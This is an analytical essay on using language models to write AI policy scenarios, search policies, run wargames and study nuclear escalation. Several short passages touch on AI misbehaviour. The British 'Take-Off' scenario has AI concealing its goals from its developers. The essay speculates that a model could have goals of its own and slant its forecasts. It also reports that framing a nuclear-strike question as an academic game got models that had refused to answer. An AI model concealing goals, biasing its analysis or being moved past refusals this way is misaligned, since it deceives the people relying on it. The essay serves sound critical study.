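These numbers measure how people reacted to two stories, so they can't show what the law would do. In one original scenario, an AI news generator invents a political scandal and the candidate drops out of the race. In the rewritten version, the article carries an "AI-generated" label, and readers pay attention to a fact-check that exposes the errors. The second story is less severe, but its readers notice the label because GPT-4 wrote the story that way, and real readers might scroll past it.

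High plausibility ratings don't solve this problem, because a believable story about a successful law doesn't show that the law would succeed. Barnett and colleagues accept this limitation, describing the effects as perceived and proposing the method as a cheap way to choose which policies deserve a proper trial. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a test of automated policy analysis, criticises their approach for scoring consequences by plausibility and instead compares simulated consequences with the historical record. It also cites a review of 35 studies that simulated groups of people with language models, 15 of which relied on plausibility alone.

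GPT-4's scenarios did not improve in every area under the law. Ratings showed no significant improvement for education, security or social cohesion, and the severity of media fatigue rose by 0.22 points, which could be chance. Having the model rewrite the same scenarios under an irrelevant law, such as a change to fishing quotas, would help separate the law's apparent effect from a general tendency to write more positive second drafts. If severity still fell by a third of a point, the original result would be very weak evidence about Article 50.

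### Two billion policies, three stories

The follow-up, *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026), covers three of the harms: political manipulation, unemployment and media sensationalism. For each harm, the researchers reused the three scenarios that GPT-4 had written in 2024, which average 342 words.

Members of the public had read these scenarios and suggested actions, such as schools teaching digital literacy or publishers disclosing their use of AI. Thirty-one of the suggestions addressed political manipulation. A policy can include or leave out each one, so there are 2³¹, or just over two billion, possible policies. The research team, acting as the expert panel, judged some actions legally or technically unworkable, which left 22 actions and about 4.2 million possible policies.

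Testing every possible policy would be impractical, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely based on evolution. It starts with a group of random policies, about 200 in the case of political manipulation, and scores each one. Policies with high scores are more likely to be chosen to swap some of their actions and form new policies. Each action also has a 3% chance of being added or removed at random. The algorithm carries the best three policies forward unchanged and repeats the process until it stops finding improvements.

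The score for each policy is

$$F=\alpha M-\beta C+\gamma D$$

Here $C$ is the cost according to the expert panel, $D$ is public support for the actions, and $M$ is the reduction in harm. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ let policymakers decide how much each part matters. To find $M$, a language model rewrites the three scenarios under the policy, and OpenAI's o3-mini rates the old and new versions in place of human readers:

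$$M=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\bigl(0.65\times\text{fall in severity}_k+0.35\times\text{fall in magnitude}_k\bigr)$$

Magnitude means the number of people affected. The researchers put $M$, $C$ and $D$ on a common scale before combining them. The table shows how the winning policies changed with the weights, averaged over the three harms.

| Weighting | Actions in the winning policy | Average fall in severity |
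|---|---|---|
| Harm, cost and support equal | 1 | 1.28 |
| Half the weight on harm | 5 | 1.58 |
| Harm only | 11 | 1.76 |

The search is useful for exploring such trade-offs. A single action achieved nearly three-quarters of the reduction that 11 actions did, at much lower cost. When the algorithm ignored cost, it often chose actions that the panel had called unworkable. Different runs usually found different policies with similar scores, so policymakers have several options to discuss.

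However, this calculation represents the future only as an average over three stories. Suppose a quarter of the ways political manipulation could happen involve private messages that no publisher or regulator sees. Three stories picked at random would all leave out this possibility 42% of the time (0.75³). If the model writes about private messages in only 5% of its stories, all three would leave it out 86% of the time (0.95³). Searching two billion policies instead of two hundred can find one that works better in the three stories, but it doesn't make those stories any more likely to include private messages.

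The stories may also have limited the policies, since people read them before suggesting actions. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that more complex scenarios by human writers might have prompted more creative suggestions. They chose generated scenarios to keep the task manageable.

Comparing many policies can also make the winner look better than it is. Suppose 200 policies are equally effective, but their scores vary by chance because the model happens to write a cheerful story for some and a gloomy one for others. If the standard deviation is 0.3 points, the best of the 200 would score about 0.8 points above the average by luck. Testing the winner again on new stories would remove this advantage.

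The ratings add more uncertainty. In the 2024 data, agreement between human raters was 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement. If that figure is roughly the correlation between two raters, the average of six ratings has a reliability of only about 0.31. The researchers therefore collected about 36 ratings for each of 18 scenarios, which would raise the reliability to about 0.73. On these scenarios, o3-mini's severity ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with the human averages. That is high enough for rough comparisons, but it shows only that the model can predict average opinion, not what a policy would achieve.

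Predicting an average rating is also easier than simulating particular people. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) gave five leading models the roles of citizens who hear arguments and may change their minds. All five failed, mostly on subjects tied to political identity, where they relied on stereotypes of the people they were playing and responded too little to the arguments. o3-mini's success doesn't justify a government replacing public consultation with models, and Barnett and colleagues explicitly oppose doing so.

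A government considering a new law could easily afford to use more stories. One run cost $60 to $180 and took a couple of days, and using 30 stories per harm would cost roughly ten times as much. Some of the stories could come from the 119 scenarios that people have already written.

### How experts made the British scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers a comparison with a process that relied on experts. The first version, from 2023, involved more than 70 experts, who chose five drivers: AI capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. Giving each driver two extreme outcomes produced 32 combinations. The team removed the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

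The vote therefore dropped eight futures that had passed the coherence test. Anyone looking for gaps in the government's preparations could start with those eight. A language model that returned five finished stories would not provide such a list.

The 2026 update kept the same drivers but split job losses from adoption, bringing the total to six. The team rewrote every scenario using new evidence from desk research, workshops and peer review. They also added a more hopeful scenario, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities. The others are Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. In Take-Off, AI surpasses experts at almost everything and conceals its goals from its developers.

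The five scenarios differ in important ways but share some assumptions. They generally link higher capability to higher adoption, although very capable AI could remain little used if laws, costs or public distrust held it back. Both scenarios in which progress slows also include a market correction in 2028 and place the slowdown after that year. A department that tested its plans against both would not find out how those plans would hold up in a crash in 2027, or in a crash during rapid progress. Shell's 1971 scenarios had the same weakness, because they all used the same date for a tax negotiation.

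Other human teams have produced similar sets of scenarios. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, also has five scenarios, ranging from a new "AI winter", in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion. CFG consulted experts too, and drew on earlier scenario projects by Shell and the US research organisation RAND. Borrowing a good method is sensible, but it makes the sets less independent of each other.

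RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reviews predictions of when AI will match people at most economically valuable work. Language models wrote most of its text, so it isn't a human-written comparison. The lead researcher supplied outlines and direction, and GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 produced drafts. The team checked and revised them in dozens of exchanges with the models.

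The reviewers corrected references to papers that didn't exist, outdated facts, and claims that sounded more certain than their sources. A careful reader can find such errors by checking the text, but can't find omissions that way. The review mostly assumes that current trends in investment and improvement continue, and states that it doesn't develop a scenario of long stagnation. The researchers may well have chosen to leave that scenario out, so its absence isn't evidence that the models failed to produce it. Because the text alone may not settle such questions, people who delegate drafting should record who chose the scope.

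### A crisis that experts keep rehearsing

Human expertise doesn't guarantee variety in crisis planning either. In October 2026 the news site Axios reported that AI companies were rehearsing for "the day after" a major AI disaster, which they thought would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. Lawson (2026) argues in *The Day After 2* that US cybersecurity policy has used the same script for thirty years: a catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterwards unless the scenario frightens it into acting sooner.

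Lawson traces the name to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. RAND turned the idea into a planning method in the early 1990s and used it in a series of exercises about cyberattacks. In one, published in 1996, Iran launched devastating attacks on its neighbours and the United States. Government exercises, a televised simulation and films from cybersecurity companies later used similar scenarios. The United States is now at war with Iran, and Lawson writes that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective part of Iran's response.

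He also points out that a frightening scenario can benefit the people who present it. The AI companies in the Axios report were trying to educate members of Congress, so they had an audience to persuade as well as a risk to prepare for.

Lawson chose examples that fit the pattern and didn't count exercises with other plots. Experts may also return to cyberattacks because the danger is real, and thirty years without a catastrophe don't rule one out. The examples are good evidence that experts can repeat the same scenario, but weak evidence about how likely such an attack is. Sarma and colleagues also describe the opposite tendency, in which people with similar training, who work in the same organisations with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risks.

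If a language model and a panel of experts both propose a cyberattack on the power grid, a planner shouldn't count that as two independent warnings. The model has probably learned the same scenario as the experts from text about crisis exercises and films.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) uses a library of crisis scenarios to work out which capabilities a government should have ready, without estimating how likely each crisis is. The paper warns that, as with any list of drivers, the choice of crisis classes limits what the method can find. The make-up of the library also implicitly weights the results, even though the method assigns no probabilities. If half the scenarios were cyberattacks, a capability that helped only against cyberattacks would appear useful in half of all crises.

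A scenario library would have a serious problem if the model filling it repeated itself. Planners could limit this by fixing the number of scenarios in each class before generating any. Rating the scenarios takes more work, because a full table in this method has 65 × 28 entries, or 1,820 judgements for each rater. The paper advises planners who want a model to do the rating to check it against expert judgement first.

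### Models as players and umpires

In a wargame, players make decisions for the sides in a simulated conflict, and those decisions shape what happens next. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes games for entertainment from serious wargames, in which experts explore the consequences of strategic decisions. A language model can play one of the sides or act as the umpire who decides what each move achieves.

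Military organisations have used language models both to play adversaries and to help umpire games. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives. In the scenario, Russia anchored a drilling platform with a naval escort in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, and NATO had to decide whether it was a commercial project or a military encroachment. On each of the game's five turns, ChatGPT was instructed to consider Russia's priorities, the influence of Russian institutions and the risk of escalation. At the US Army War College, a few seminars used language models to speed up the umpire's work, according to the college's journal War Room (2026).

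Supporters expect language models to widen the range of moves players can make in wargames. A conventional computer wargame allows only the moves that its designer programmed. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) argues that an ideal model-run game would be limited only by what is plausible. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* adds that cheaper tools would let more people take part and bring more diverse ideas into foreign policy.

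Both arguments are reasonable, but they concern what players are allowed to do. The outcome also depends on what the umpire considers plausible. If the umpire is a model that predicts an unusual move would fail, the move will fail in the game, however inventive the player was. Planners could test for this by giving the same unusual moves to several human umpires and several models, then comparing their rulings.

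As players, models may also represent too narrow a range of people. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with human experts in a wargame and found notable differences in their strategic preferences. When a model simulated a discussion among a team of players, the dialogue was poor and the players got along implausibly well. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their decisions. Those models are old, but the test is easy to repeat. If a simulated cabinet makes the same choices even when a planner gives it very different members, running the game many times won't reveal much about how other leaders might act.

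### Reading the escalation results

The best-known finding about models in wargames is that they escalate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which all five models tested were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear weapons. Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in simulated nuclear crises for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He concluded that they reason about credibility, reputation and their opponents' thinking much as strategists do, and that their training made escalation less likely but did not rule it out.

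The models' behavior depended heavily on the conditions of the game. Claude Sonnet 4 was patient when the game had no fixed end, but took nuclear gambles when it faced a deadline. GPT-5.2 tried to restrict its targets even as it escalated to strategic nuclear war. A planner who ran only one version of the game could therefore misjudge either model.

The results led to headlines that Panda and Reddie (2026) call alarming in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. Payne thinks such games offer real insight into strategy. In response, the blog post *The Models Learned Escalation From Us* (2026) argues that they reveal the habits of particular models under pressure, not truths about nuclear conflict. The effect of deadlines supports the more cautious reading. If changing the deadline changes a model's behaviour this much, the share of games that end in nuclear war can't tell us how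 likely a real nuclear war is.

A later experiment shows how a game's rules can produce escalation. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game for two models, the rate of nuclear launches was 78% under the later, consistent version of the rules. Launches came between turns 16 and 23, as most models followed the same plan: they built a uranium economy, a silo and a scout, then fired when ready. Winning with conventional forces required a longer and more complicated plan, which only three models managed. The researchers withdrew their earlier description of the launches as a "failure of deterrence". The models may simply have found the easiest way to win.

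People also play differently depending on a wargame's format. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) cites a 2021 study by Emery, which predates current language models and found that computer-assisted wargaming could lead to more rational play but also more nuclear use. Some of a model's apparent aggression may therefore come from the format. A fair test would have people play the same game with the same information and deadlines.

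Models can also leave out nuclear war. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine models took part when researchers framed the same decision as a move in an academic game about two fictional countries. The wording of a prompt may therefore determine whether a planner's scenarios contain no nuclear use or a great deal of it.

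### Whether a model has a stake in the future of AI

Scenarios about AI raise a further concern, because the model is an example of the technology it describes and its developer has money at stake. A model's scenarios might favour AI because its training text does, or because its developer rewarded favourable answers. More speculatively, the model might have acquired goals of its own, like the systems in the British Take-Off scenario, and write futures in which restricting AI always turns out badly. These three causes would produce much the same scenarios, so finding a bias wouldn't show which one was responsible.

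Most of the evidence is indirect. The studies of models' leanings found that models recommend AI unusually often, and that some favour their own developer in career advice. However, GPT-4 wrote scenarios of severe harm from AI when Barnett and colleagues asked for them. It didn't avoid criticism of AI in general, although in many of its stories a labelling law made the harm milder.

The RAND review is more relevant here because three models drafted a long text about the future of their own technology. Sarma and colleagues saw no sign that the models' errors pushed the analysis in one direction, but they remained alert to blind spots that the models might share. Their finding is reassuring about the errors they caught, but it isn't a test of bias, because nobody wrote the same review without models for comparison. The review also recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the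 organisations whose futures they predict. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made the models that drafted the review, so by that standard the independence had to come from the human reviewers.

Planners can test for favouritism towards a developer. They could ask models from those three companies for scenarios in which an AI system causes a serious accident, using a brief that names all three companies and leaves open which one is responsible. Suppose OpenAI is responsible in 2 of 30 scenarios from its own model, but in 11 and 12 of 30 from the other two. Differences in the companies' safety records couldn't explain that gap, because all three models were given the same companies to choose from. The test would miss a bias that all the models share, such as a tendency to show every accident leading to better AI rather than less AI. To detect that, planners would need people, including some from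 outside the AI industry, to write scenarios from the same brief.
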